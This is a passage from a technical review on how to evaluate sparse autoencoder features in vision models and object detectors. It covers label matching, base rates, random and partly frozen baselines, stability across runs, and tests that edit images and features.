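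With CLIP, SAE features matched COCO's objects notably better than CUB's attributes. On both datasets, groups of up to three features beat the best single feature for every type of SAE. On CUB, every SAE scored well below linear probes on the same vectors, so the vectors contained much more information about the attributes than single features or small groups recovered. When Klotz and colleagues allowed groups of up to 20 features for one SAE on CUB, the groups for half of the attributes had five or fewer features, and very few had more than ten.

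The best dictionary size depended on the dataset and the SAE. On CUB, the group score peaked at 256 features for Matryoshka, 512 for BatchTopK and 2,048 for TopK. For JumpReLU, it dipped at 256 features and then rose as the dictionary grew to 4,096. On COCO, scores mostly rose with dictionary size and then levelled off. Klotz and colleagues suggest that COCO's more varied scenes need more features. CUB is also much smaller than COCO, with about 6,000 training images. BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed held-out CUB images less well as their dictionaries grew, which is a sign of overfitting.

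Sparsity had a clearer effect. With 1,024 features, the match on CUB was best when $k$, the number of features active per image, was 16 or 32. On COCO, the match stayed stable up to 32. It fell on both datasets at 64 or 128, which supports including small values of $k$ in a first run on a detector.

The comparison can't establish that parts are harder for SAEs than objects, because CUB's labels describe the attributes of parts rather than the parts themselves. Nearly every bird has a breast, for example, and the label is about whether it is striped. One set of features matched to "orange upperparts" also fired on birds with orange underparts, so they had captured the colour but not its location. This failure to combine a colour with a part doesn't rule out a feature for breasts.

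The two tests differ in almost every other way too. Klotz and colleagues attribute COCO's better scores to its smaller set of higher-level concepts, which are easier to tell apart. A yellow crown looks much more like a yellow throat than a giraffe looks like a bus. CUB's labels also contain errors, such as a bird with a visibly striped breast that isn't labelled as striped. Rarity matters for some attributes, such as purple underparts, for which none of the four strongest images was correct. But rarity probably doesn't explain the overall gap, because the average CUB image has 32 of the 312 attributes (about 10%), while the average COCO image has only three or four of the 80 classes (about 4%).

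Object labels can also miss what a feature represents. The four strongest images for a feature matched to "sports ball" all showed tennis, but at least one contained no visible ball. The feature may represent tennis as an activity, but COCO has no label for that, so a list of object scores would show it as a poor ball feature.

### Scene regions and fish parts in DINOv3

Tests on image patches can check where a feature fires as well as whether it fires. Mencattini and colleagues point out that whole-image labels don't distinguish a feature that fires on the object from one that fires on its surroundings. A feature for the grass around dogs could score well for "dog" if it fires in photographs of dogs, but it would score poorly if the places where it fires were compared with an outline of the dog.

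Stevens, Beattie and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, used such outlines to test whether SAEs on the image encoder DINOv3 rediscover known concepts. They divided each image into a 16-by-16 grid and trained SAEs with 16,384 features on 100 million patch vectors from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, without labels. They then tested the SAEs on ADE20K, a set of indoor and outdoor scenes in which people have outlined 150 classes, including person, wall and toilet.

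For each class, Stevens and colleagues fitted a small logistic regression to every feature separately and selected the feature that best predicted which training patches belonged to the class. They then scored the selected features on other images. Using different images matters because, with 16,384 candidates, some features will fit the training patches partly by luck.

| Method | Variance explained | Mean average precision | Precision in top 16 patches | Classes with average precision of at least 0.3 |
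|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means clusters | 38% | 0.03 | 0.80 | 3% |
| Ordinary SAE | 54% | 0.31 | 0.75 | 42% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 30% | 0.32 | 0.81 | 45% |

The Matryoshka SAE had a usable feature for nearly half of the classes, but more than half had no feature that reached even 0.3. The k-means row shows that top-activating examples can be misleading. The clusters look as good as the SAE features when judged by their 16 strongest patches, but they fail almost completely as detectors of whole classes.

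Better reconstruction did not mean a better match with the labels. The Matryoshka SAE matched slightly more classes than the ordinary one, although it explained much less of the variance. It also used only about 6.5 active features per patch, compared with 64 for the ordinary one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Matryoshka training. Similarly, SAEs on the smallest DINOv3 model explained 71% of the variance and found 25% of the classes, while those on the largest explained 30% and found 45%. Later layers were also harder to reconstruct, but their features matched the labels better.

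Stevens and colleagues repeated the test on body parts. They trained SAEs on 56,300 photographs of fish and scored them on 4,600 others in which people had outlined ten parts, such as the head, eye and dorsal fin. Mean average precision was 0.61, and nine of the ten parts had a feature that reached 0.3. Parts that covered more patches had better matches.

The fish parts scored higher than the mostly object-level classes of ADE20K, the reverse of what CUB and COCO might suggest. This comparison is no fairer than the one between CUB and COCO, because pictures of fish resemble one another far more than scenes do, the SAEs were trained on fish, and they had only ten parts to match. Still, the result rules out the general claim that SAEs can't find parts. Comparing the levels fairly would require part and object labels on the same images, and features from the same SAE.

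Broad categories need yet another kind of label. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) looked for them in DINOv2 using ontological coverage, a score for how well a feature captures a concept that includes several narrower ones. Of 491,520 SAE features across all layers, 593 scored above 0.75, compared with 6 of the same number of random vectors. None of the encoder's 61,440 original units did, though about 74 would have at the SAE's rate. SAEs can therefore find some broad categories, but only 0.12% of their features scored this high.

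### Good reconstruction, poor predictions

The prediction test that Chiaburu and colleagues published in September 2026 needs no fixed list of concepts, because a language model writes the labels. They ran it on three image encoders, three datasets and three types of SAE, each with 12,288 features. For each of the 27 combinations, they tested up to 200 of the most active features. The table gives each SAE type's average over the nine combinations of encoder and dataset. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose one feature at a time and subtract its contribution before choosing the next.

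| SAE | Features active per patch | Variance explained | Average prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | about 6,100 | 93–99% | 0.26 |
| TopK | about 2,400 | 90–99% | 0.08 |
| Matching Pursuit | about 100 | 89–99% | 0.35 |

All the SAEs reconstructed the vectors well, but their labels predicted activations only weakly to moderately. Each patch vector had 384 or 768 dimensions, and the ReLU and TopK SAEs used several times that many active features. The experiments by Klotz and colleagues used only 32, so the low score for TopK is weak evidence against TopK SAEs with a typical $k$.

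The study gives a stronger reason to distrust any single score, because whether the SAE appeared to make the encoder easier to interpret depended on the score used. On bird photographs, SAE features from DINOv2's last layer had a higher prediction score than the encoder's original units (0.35 against 0.28) but a lower MonoSemanticity score (0.050 against 0.060). Neither score correlated strongly with reconstruction quality. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that evaluation needs known correct answers.

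Scoring features against a labelled dataset can match them only to concepts the dataset labels. Two of the features that Chiaburu and colleagues showed to volunteers fired on tree branches and on water, and most people identified both. But the photographs came from CUB, whose attributes describe only birds, so the two features would appear to match nothing if they were scored against those attributes.

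### Labels for each level in a detector

No published study has scored SAE features from a box detector in this way. The datasets for doing so exist at most levels.

| Level | Datasets | What people labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Part | Pascal-Part, PartImageNet, ADE20K | outlines of parts, such as hands or heads |
| Object | COCO, ADE20K | boxes or outlines of whole objects |
| Broad category | COCO, with merged classes | "animal" as any of its ten animal classes |
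| Activity | action40 | one of 40 human actions |
| Scene | ADE20K, Places365, SUN397 | one of several hundred kinds of place |

ADE20K is the best starting point because it labels parts, objects and scenes in the same photographs. Using the same photographs removes the main confounder in the comparisons of birds with everyday objects and of fish with rooms. COCO-Stuff, which adds outlines of grass, sky and similar regions to COCO's photographs, would help show whether a supposed dog feature responds to grass.

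"Playing outdoors" has no ready-made label in any of these sets. Someone would have to define it, for instance as at least one person playing a game or sport in the open air, and have two people label the same photographs to see how often they agree. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* ranks features separately for objects and for the relation between them, and a similar design would be useful here, with separate labels for people, balls, outdoor settings and play itself. If a feature scores as well for "outdoors" as for "playing outdoors", the evidence does not justify the more specific name. That study ranks features by AUC, but AUPRC would be safer for a rare activity.

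### Matching labels to boxes

For objects, the matching can follow the usual rule for scoring detectors. The detector runs with a fixed prompt, and only queries above a stated confidence threshold are kept. A query gets the label "dog" if its final box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with a labelled dog. The label must come from the dataset, because using the detector's own output as the label would give higher scores to features that match the detector's mistakes.

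The same rule fails for parts. A 40 by 40 pixel hand inside a person's 200 by 400 pixel box has an IoU of 1,600 / 80,000 = 0.02 with that box. Two labels would solve this. The first, "this box is around a hand", applies to queries whose box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the hand itself. The second, "this person has a visible hand", applies to queries matched to a person whose outline includes a labelled hand. A feature might match only one of these labels, and it would be useful to know which. Scoring should leave out photographs without part labels, as Network Dissection does, because they may still show hands.

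A scene label applies to the whole photograph, so each photograph should count once. The share of confident queries on which a feature fires is a fairer measure than whether it fires on any of them, because the latter favours crowded pictures. A feature that fires at random on 1% of queries would fire on at least one confident query in about 5% of pictures with five such queries and about 39% of those with fifty, so it might appear to detect markets or stadiums. Activity labels can be scored per person or per photograph, depending on which they describe.

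As in the test of written labels, researchers should select both single features and groups of features on one half of the photographs and score them on the other half. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) shows how to apply the same rules to 1,000 kinds of object, 397 kinds of scene and 47 textures. It selects one or five features per category from 50 training images, then computes AUPRC on the full test set. Scenes may need extra images, because Network Dissection's dataset had an average of only 38 examples of each scene, compared with 854 of each part. With 38 examples, the standard error of a feature's recall can reach 8 percentage points.

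### A base rate for each level

Raw scores from different levels aren't comparable, because some concepts are more common than others. The table shows a feature that fires on 80% of the cases with its concept and 5% of those without it. Only the base rate, the share of cases that have the concept, changes from row to row.

| Base rate | Possible example | F1 of the feature | F1 of a feature that always fires |
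|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | visible hands, among people | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| 10% | animals, among confident boxes | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| 1% | parks, among photographs | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The feature recognises hands and parks equally well, but a reader who saw only the third column would conclude that the detector represents hands well and parks badly. The last column gives the baseline, $2p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the base rate. An F1 of 0.50 would be below this baseline for hands and well above it for parks. AUPRC also depends on the base rate, since a random ordering scores about $p$.

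Each score should appear next to the concept's base rate and the score of a feature that always fires. To compare parts, objects and scenes, one can sample the test cases so that every concept has the same base rate, say 10%, and repeat the sampling to see how much the result varies. A linear probe on the same vectors estimates how well a linear readout can detect each concept. If the probe also fails for parks, the information may be missing from the queries or present in a form that a linear readout can't use, so a low SAE score is weak evidence about the quality of the SAE.

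## Comparing with untrained autoencoders, repeated runs and simpler methods

A feature's score for "hand" means little unless we know how high meaningless features would score. The best match to a label among thousands of features will look fairly good even if the SAE learned nothing in training.

### Good matches by chance

Suppose 500 boxes include 10 with a hand, and each feature fires on 10 boxes chosen at random. If $X$ of a feature's firings are on hands, its F1 is $2X/(10+10) = X/10$. The average $X$ is 0.2, so a typical random feature scores 0.02. But the search keeps only the best feature. The chance that a random feature fires on at least three of the hands is about 1 in 1,550, so among 4,096 features we should expect two or three that do. With $n$ features, the expected best score is

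$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best } F_1] = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\Big(1 - P(X<j)^n\Big),$$

which comes to about 0.19 for 128 features and 0.30 for 4,096. A score of 0.30 could easily pass for a weak hand feature.

More data reduces this kind of luck. With 50,000 boxes, 1,000 of them hands, and features that each fire on 1,000 boxes, the best of 4,096 random features scores only about 0.04. Selecting the feature on half of the photographs and scoring it on the other half also helps, because a lucky feature's expected score on the second half falls to 0.02.

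An untrained SAE has random weights, but it also has the advantage of computing its features from real activations. A detector tends to produce similar activations for similar objects, so a random direction may fire on many dogs and few people. Splitting the photographs doesn't remove this advantage, because the direction may do the same on new photographs. The untrained baseline measures how much of a match comes from how the detector organises its activations rather than from training the SAE.

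Statisticians also have methods for limiting false matches when they test many candidates. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied one of them, knockoffs, to a small language model, Pythia-70M. The method gives each feature a fake copy that has the same correlations with the other features but adds no information about the label. A classifier then receives both, and the method keeps features whose weights exceed their copies' by a margin chosen so that, on average, at most 10% of the kept features should be false matches.

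Of the 512 most active features, 129 passed the test for relevance to whether a film review was positive. The other 75% may still carry relevant signal, contrary to Enkhbayar's conclusion, because a feature can also fail when another one carries the same information. The 10% limit depends on the copies being realistic, but Enkhbayar drew them from a bell-shaped distribution, whereas SAE activations are never negative and often exactly zero.

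### Scores with and without training

Klotz and colleagues tested whether common scores distinguish trained SAEs from untrained ones. They compared SAEs trained on CLIP with a TopK SAE that had random weights and with random activations, using the bird photographs and COCO.

| Score | Untrained SAE, compared with trained ones | Random activations, compared with trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Match with human labels | clearly lower | clearly lower |
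| MonoSemanticity score | little different | little different |
| Feature Monosemanticity Score | little different on birds, but not on COCO | little different on birds, but not on COCO |
| Neighbourhood similarity | higher | lower |

Features matched the labels less well, both singly and in groups of up to three. The MonoSemanticity score, which measures how similar a feature's images are to one another, barely changed. The similarly named Feature Monosemanticity Score is a different measure, based on a predictor trained to relate features to labelled attributes.

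Neighbourhood similarity measures whether images with nearby CLIP vectors also have nearby SAE activations. The untrained SAE probably did well on it because random projections tend to preserve distances. A high value is therefore weak evidence that features have meanings.

Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that their MonoSemanticity result is limited because they averaged the score over all features, although Pach and colleagues designed it for individual features. The best features of a trained SAE may still be more coherent than the best of an untrained one.

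The untrained SAE's match with labels rose steadily as its dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 features, for both CLIP and DINOv2 and on both datasets. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the untrained score before comparing dictionaries of different sizes. The result also depends on the matching method. When they matched single features by activation strength instead of by whether the feature fired, trained SAEs on the bird photographs scored below the untrained baseline.

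These results weaken claims based only on how coherent a feature's images look, including the claim for Grounding DINO. Its decoder already produces similar queries for similar objects, so an untrained SAE might also produce sets of 64 boxes that mostly show animals or hands. To test this, people could try to name 200 features from the trained SAE and 200 from an untrained one, mixed together, without knowing which SAE each came from. If they could name 60% of the trained features and 45% of the untrained ones, training would account for only 15 of the 60 percentage points.

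### Partly random autoencoders

A fully random SAE is fairly easy to beat. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built baselines that are harder to beat by training only part of the SAE. The frozen-decoder version keeps every feature's direction at its random starting value. The frozen-encoder version does the same for the weights that determine what each feature responds to. The soft-frozen version lets the directions change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

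The researchers trained these versions and ordinary SAEs on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The table gives averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma's 26 layers.

| Version | Variance explained | Accuracy with the best single feature | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
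| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The accuracy column shows how well a classifier can predict a concept, such as a person's profession or the language of a text, from one feature. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing the features alters one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, while leaving other facts alone. In another test, a language model used the features' written labels to predict where they fire, and was right 90% of the time for the trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

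Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these scores can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They say they are criticizing the evaluation methods, not rejecting SAEs.

Korznikov and colleagues' strongest baseline, the soft-frozen SAE, is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a concept's direction at right angles to that point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the soft-frozen SAE can align with a concept nearly thirty times better than chance. Even their strictest limit, 0.95, allows a cosine of 0.31. They calculate that a random direction has almost no chance of starting with a cosine of at least 0.8 to a given concept's direction, which rules out close alignment but not useful partial alignment.

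The stricter baselines did worse on most measures. Only about 30% of the frozen-encoder features had labels that predicted when they fired with more than 70% accuracy. Across all models and layers, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the frozen versions in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 41 of the 60 comparisons on single-feature accuracy and editing. Training helps, but by less than a reader would guess from the trained SAEs' scores alone.

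Noise in the tests may hide some real differences. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the suite from which Korznikov and colleagues took their single-feature and editing tests. Two other scores in the suite failed several checks. The remaining scores were less reliable than researchers had assumed: they varied more across repeated evaluations of the same SAE and distinguished less well between better and worse SAEs.

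There is much less evidence from images. Korznikov and colleagues compared existing SAEs on four layers of CLIP with versions that had random weights. They inspected images from four points in each feature's activation range but did not compute a score. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous.

For new SAE designs, they recommend training all three frozen versions on the same data and reporting the gap separately for each score. This would be practical for the small SAE in the Grounding DINO run sketched earlier.

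### Autoencoders on untrained networks

All the baselines so far keep the trained network and change the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead trained ordinary SAEs on networks with random weights. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one random version, they replaced every weight with noise that had the same average and spread as the original weights. In another, they kept the trained word vectors and randomised the rest. A third was the model before any training.

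A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE, and another test measured how well each label predicted where its feature fires. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model but were further apart in the smaller models. In a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores were close to chance.

A likely explanation is that text already consists of many distinct, rare items, and that a random network preserves much of this structure. Heap and colleagues found support for this in toy models but leave the cause open. They also found that features in later layers of the trained network fired on a wider variety of words, while features in the random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few words at every layer. The label scores didn't reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average label score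 doesn't demonstrate that SAEs find what a trained network has learned, not that SAEs fail to find it.

The same test would be informative for a detector. An image backbone with random weights still preserves some information about colour, brightness and texture, so an SAE trained on it might find features for grass or sky. It would be more surprising to find a feature that fires on fish, birds and horses but not on furniture, since animals look so different from one another. The baseline is therefore likely to matter most for colours, textures and visually distinctive parts. But for any concept, a match that is equally strong in the random detector can't count as something the trained detector learned.

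### Small changes to the input

A useful feature should also keep its meaning when the input changes slightly. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found that tiny deliberate changes to a text can alter which SAE features fire while barely affecting the language model's own activations (*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, first titled *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*). They tested deliberate changes on two families of language models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3, so the result doesn't show how often this happens with images or with accidental changes.

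The toy example from earlier suggests how this can happen in a TopK SAE. The SAE keeps features 1 and 4, with readings of 5.0 and 5.8, and drops feature 5, with a reading of 4.5. Moving the activation in the right direction by a little over 8% of its length makes the readings of features 1 and 5 equal, and moving it any further makes feature 5 active instead of feature 1. The detector's output might hardly change, but someone reading the names of the active features would see a different explanation.

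For a detector, a reasonable first test would be whether the same SAE features stay active after small changes to an image. One could slightly brighten or compress a photograph, match each query to the one in the new version whose box overlaps it most, and count the active features they share. Suppose a dog's query keeps 24 of its 32 active features. If queries from photographs of two different dogs also share 24, the features are no more consistent for one dog than across different dogs.

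### Training twice

Two SAEs trained on the same data with the same settings can learn different features if they start from different random weights. A feature for hands that appears in only one of five runs is weak evidence that the detector represents hands as a separate concept.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured this in image models. They paired each feature in one run with a feature in another so as to make the average cosine similarity as high as possible:

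$$\text{Stability} = \max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}$$

Here $d_i$ and $d'_i$ are the unit-length feature directions in the two runs, and $\pi$ pairs them one to one. The table shows results for DINOv2 with 2,000 features. The last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers made collages of four objects and looked for the feature that best detected each one.

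| Method | Variance explained | Stability | Accuracy on collages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 83.9% | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation | 67.4% | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Convex matrix factorisation | 55.5% | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 | 0.94 |

An average stability of about 0.5 doesn't establish that half the concepts return and half are new, although the researchers interpret it that way as a first approximation. The stability would be 0.54 if 54 of 100 features returned exactly and the others had no counterpart, but also if every feature had a counterpart with a cosine of 0.54. Counting the features whose counterpart has a cosine of at least 0.8 would give 54 in the first case and none in the second. For a detector, it would also make sense to check whether matched features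 fire on the same boxes, since slightly different directions can pick out the same objects.

The archetypal SAE gets its stability by requiring each feature's direction to be a weighted average of cluster centres, which it finds by grouping the activations into 32,000 clusters. The relaxed version allows a small deviation from that average. The constraint prevents directions from drifting into regions with no data. Part of the stability may also come from the starting point. In the published pseudocode, each direction starts at one of the cluster centres, so runs that reuse the same centres also start from the same directions.

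*Beyond SAEs*, from October 2026, removes the encoder, which ordinarily estimates all the activations in one step. Instead, it solves a small optimisation problem for every input to find the activations that best rebuild it with few features. It then adjusts the sizes of those activations without the sparsity penalty, updates the directions, and repeats. Across four settings with image and language models, its directions were 17.6% more consistent between runs than the average of six types of SAE, and its activations were 35.9% more consistent. The gain over the best of the six may be smaller.

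An SAE's encoder can estimate activations poorly even when the directions are right. In artificial data with 3,072 known features, a TopK SAE recovered the directions almost perfectly, with an average cosine of 0.98. The correlation between its activations and the true ones was 0.86, rising to 0.95 when the researchers kept the directions and recomputed the activations one input at a time. A hand feature that misses many hands may therefore have a good direction but a poor encoder. Recomputing its activations on labelled boxes would help show whether this is so.

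Stability is only indirect evidence that features are correct, since a method can repeat the same mistake in every run. In artificial data, though, the methods and settings that gave more consistent directions also tended to match the true directions better, with a correlation of 0.90.

SAEs are particularly weak at finding rare concepts. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. TopK recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200. *Beyond SAEs* also found that recovery got worse with larger dictionaries and less even frequencies, but in its data TopK failed in the largest dictionary even when all features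 were equally common. It isn't clear which of these artificial settings most resembles a detector. Hands holding knives are rare in everyday photographs, so we can conclude little about the detector from a run that finds no such feature.

### Neurons, clusters, factorisation and probes

An SAE takes more work than several older methods, so it should find something they don't. The easiest alternative is to use the individual numbers in an activation vector, which requires no further training. When Chiaburu and colleagues compared the two on DINOv2, SAE features beat the original units on one score but not on the other. In a detector's queries, the individual numbers have no special status, so units inside the feed-forward blocks would be a fairer comparison.

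Clustering and matrix factorisation are more similar to SAEs. K-means clustering amounts to an SAE that allows only one active feature per input. Matrix factorisation also rebuilds activations from a set of directions, with restrictions such as allowing only nonnegative amounts of each. In the DINOv2 table, both kinds of factorisation were much more stable than ordinary SAEs but explained less of the variance.

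On the collages, ordinary SAEs did about as well as the simpler methods. The TopK SAE scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for k-means and 0.80 for principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions of variation. These scores are less impressive than they look because each collage contains four objects from a set of 9 to 20, so always answering "absent" would be right between 56% and 80% of the time. Every method also had exactly as many features as there were objects, so the comparison didn't test the large dictionaries that SAEs are supposed to handle well. The advantage of SAEs over clustering depends on the task, since SAE features were far better than k-means clusters at detecting whole classes in Stevens and colleagues' scene photographs.

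Linear probes are a harder comparison because they learn from labels, and every SAE fell well short of them on the bird attributes. For language models, Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 case study of classifiers built on small numbers of SAE features as evidence that such features generalise poorly. They also cite two studies in which simpler approaches often did better on practical tasks. Someone who wants to detect hands in a detector's queries and already has labels for them should probably train a probe.

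The usual reply, which Peng and colleagues make in their position paper, is that SAEs are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for detecting known ones. A probe can find only concepts that someone has labelled. In DINOv2, the archetypal SAE found one feature that fired on barbers but not their clients, and another that fired on the shadows of dogs. Few people would have thought to label either. These are selected examples without scores, but they illustrate what can be found without labels.

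An SAE can suggest concepts that nobody has labelled, which is a good reason not to dismiss it for losing to a probe. Controls are still needed, because people can see patterns in the top examples of random features, and clustering can also suggest unlabelled concepts. A fair comparison would take 200 candidates each from a trained SAE, an untrained SAE and k-means, all using the same detector queries. People who don't know which method produced each candidate would name them, and others would check the names on new boxes. The method whose names are most often correct on the new boxes is the best tool for discovery. If an SAE suggests "hand mistaken for a phone", a few hundred new labels would be enough to train a probe for it, and the SAE would have been useful even if the probe then detects the concept better.

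## Testing causes by editing images and features

Editing an image tests whether a feature responds to the concept, and editing the feature's activation tests whether the detector uses that feature. Label matches and repeated runs don't establish either point. Both edits are needed because a feature can pass one test and fail the other.

### Image pairs that differ in one thing

For image edits, Klotz and colleagues built two sets of paired pictures. Each pair in synCUB shows the same bird before and after one attribute changes, such as its breast pattern going from solid to spotted. An image generator receives the original, a reference photograph with the new attribute, and an instruction to leave everything else unchanged. In synCOCO, the generator removes every instance of one object class from an everyday photograph. The researchers didn't try adding objects, because the results would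 often look unrealistic.

Clean edits were hard to produce. Of 9,000 generated synCOCO pairs, 2,534 ended up in the dataset. An automatic classifier passed 2,504 pairs, but people then rejected 36% of those, mostly because part of the object was still visible. No removal of a computer mouse was good enough. synCUB kept 2,933 of 3,063 pairs, but in a blind recheck people rejected about one in ten of the pairs the classifier hadn't flagged. It would be sensible to check every pair when removing hands this way.

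The score that goes with these datasets is the targeted attribute perturbation alignment score, or TAPAScore. It starts from the groups of features already matched to each attribute's labels. Let $I_{\text{add}}$ be the group for the attribute that the edit adds and $I_{\text{rem}}$ the group for the one it removes. With $z_i$ equal to 1 if feature $i$ fires on the original and 0 if not, and $\hat z_i$ the same for the edited picture, each pair gets two numbers:

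$$\delta_{\text{add}} = \max_{i \in I_{\text{add}}} \hat z_i - \max_{i \in I_{\text{add}}} z_i, \qquad \delta_{\text{rem}} = \max_{i \in I_{\text{rem}}} \hat z_i - \max_{i \in I_{\text{rem}}} z_i$$

Taking the maximum means that a group counts as firing if any of its features does. Averaging over all pairs gives $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$, and

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

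Suppose 100 pictures showing a solid breast are each edited to show a spotted one. The "spotted" group fires on 10 originals and 70 edited pictures, so $\Delta_{\text{add}} = 0.6$. The "solid" group fires on 80 originals and 30 edited pictures, so $\Delta_{\text{rem}} = -0.5$. The score is 1.1 out of a possible 2. synCOCO contains only removals, so $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is set to 0 and the maximum is 1.

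A group can score low on synCOCO because it rarely fires on the originals or because it keeps firing after the object disappears. A group that fires on only 40% of the originals can't score above 0.4, even if it switches off every time the object disappears. For a detector, it would be better to report separately how often the group fires before the edit and how often a firing group then switches off.

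TAPAScore separated trained SAEs from untrained ones more clearly than any other measure Klotz and colleagues tried, and untrained SAEs scored close to zero. Its results also differed from those of the label match. The table shows how the score for groups of up to three features changed as dictionaries on CLIP grew from 128 to 4,096 features.

| SAE | Response to edited birds | Response to removed objects |
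|---|---|---|
| TopK | peaks early, then falls sharply | falls in the larger dictionaries |
| BatchTopK | rises and falls with the label match | falls in the larger dictionaries |
| JumpReLU | roughly stable | falls only at 4,096 features |
| Matryoshka | rises and falls with the label match | best at 2,048 features, but lower overall than the others |

For TopK on birds, increasing the dictionary size up to 2,048 features improved the label match but worsened the response to edits. On COCO, for three of the four types, the response to edits fell at sizes where the label match was still rising or had levelled off. The declines were milder with DINOv2, and the Matryoshka SAE responded best to edited birds in its largest dictionaries, so no single dictionary size is safe in every case.

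Context may explain part of the divergence. The "sports ball" feature whose top pictures all showed tennis can match the labels well because tennis photographs usually contain a ball. If the generator removes the ball but leaves the court, a tennis feature stays active. A larger dictionary has room for more features like this. Across SAE types and sizes on COCO, the correlation between label match and response to edits was near zero for groups and negative for single features. The hand feature that best matches the labels in a detector may therefore not be the one that responds best when the hand is removed.

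Klotz and colleagues also checked whether an edit disturbs groups matched to attributes it wasn't meant to change. On average, 12% of these groups switched on or off in synCOCO and 21% in synCUB. They consider this low, but 21% is a lot for an edit that is supposed to change one thing. Some of these switches may come from traces the generator leaves in the image. A simple control would be to have the generator redraw an irrelevant patch of wall and count how many features change.

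It also matters which part of the picture the edit removes. Han and colleagues tested which inserted patches would restore or suppress a CLIP feature. Patches chosen by tracing what caused the activation did this better than patches chosen because the feature fired on them. One "roaring face" feature depended on eyes and a nose together, so closing the mouth would have tested the wrong part of the face.

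### Editing a feature inside a detector

To edit a feature, we encode a query with the SAE, change one activation, decode, and let the detector finish. The SAE never rebuilds the query perfectly, so this would also introduce its reconstruction error. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, a different study from the one on scene regions and fish parts, avoid this by adding the error back. If $e = x - \hat{x}$ is the error and feature $i$ changes from $z_i$ to $z_i'$, the detector receives

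$$x' = \hat{x}' + e = x + (z_i' - z_i)\,d_i.$$

This edit moves the query along the feature's direction $d_i$ and leaves whatever the SAE failed to capture unchanged. If the SAE was trained on normalised vectors, the change must be converted back to the original scale. Three choices of $z_i'$ are useful.

| Edit | New activation | Change to the query | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0 | $-z_i d_i$ | whether this detection depends on the feature |
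| Scaling | $\gamma z_i$ | $(\gamma - 1)z_i d_i$ | whether the output changes steadily with the feature's strength |
| Swapping | the value $s_i$ from another photograph | $(s_i - z_i)d_i$ | whether the feature carries a difference between two photographs |

*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) scales features in image encoders in much the same way, subtracting the original reconstruction from the amplified one, but it amplifies all active features at once. Scaling can't activate a feature whose value is zero, so activating one requires a swap.

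Researchers often swap a whole activation instead of one feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes this method, called activation patching, as saving an activation from one run and substituting it for the corresponding one in another. The result depends on the layer, as *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found with vision transformers that count objects. Inserting the vector of an additional object changed the count from 1 to 2, but only in early layers. In the middle layers, moving an object's vector from a one-object picture to a two-object picture changed the count from 2 to 1, although that object was in both pictures. By then, its vector evidently carried information about the rest of the scene. A detector's phone query may also carry such information, so swapping the whole query could transfer information about the park as well as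 the hand.

In Grounding DINO, later decoder layers attend to the image again, so they could restore hand information removed by an edit at layer 4. The detector may therefore still use the hand even if the edit doesn't change the output. It would help to check whether a linear probe can read "hand" from the query one layer later, and to repeat the edit at several layers and on all nearby queries.

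The measurements should cover everything the detector outputs:

- **Class score**, before its conversion to a probability. A probability close to 1 hardly moves even when the evidence behind it drops a good deal.
- **Box position**, as the overlap between the box before and after the edit, and between each of these and the labelled box.
- **Missed detections**, meaning labelled objects that the detector found before the edit and no longer finds at a fixed confidence threshold.
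- **False detections**, meaning boxes above the threshold that match no labelled object.

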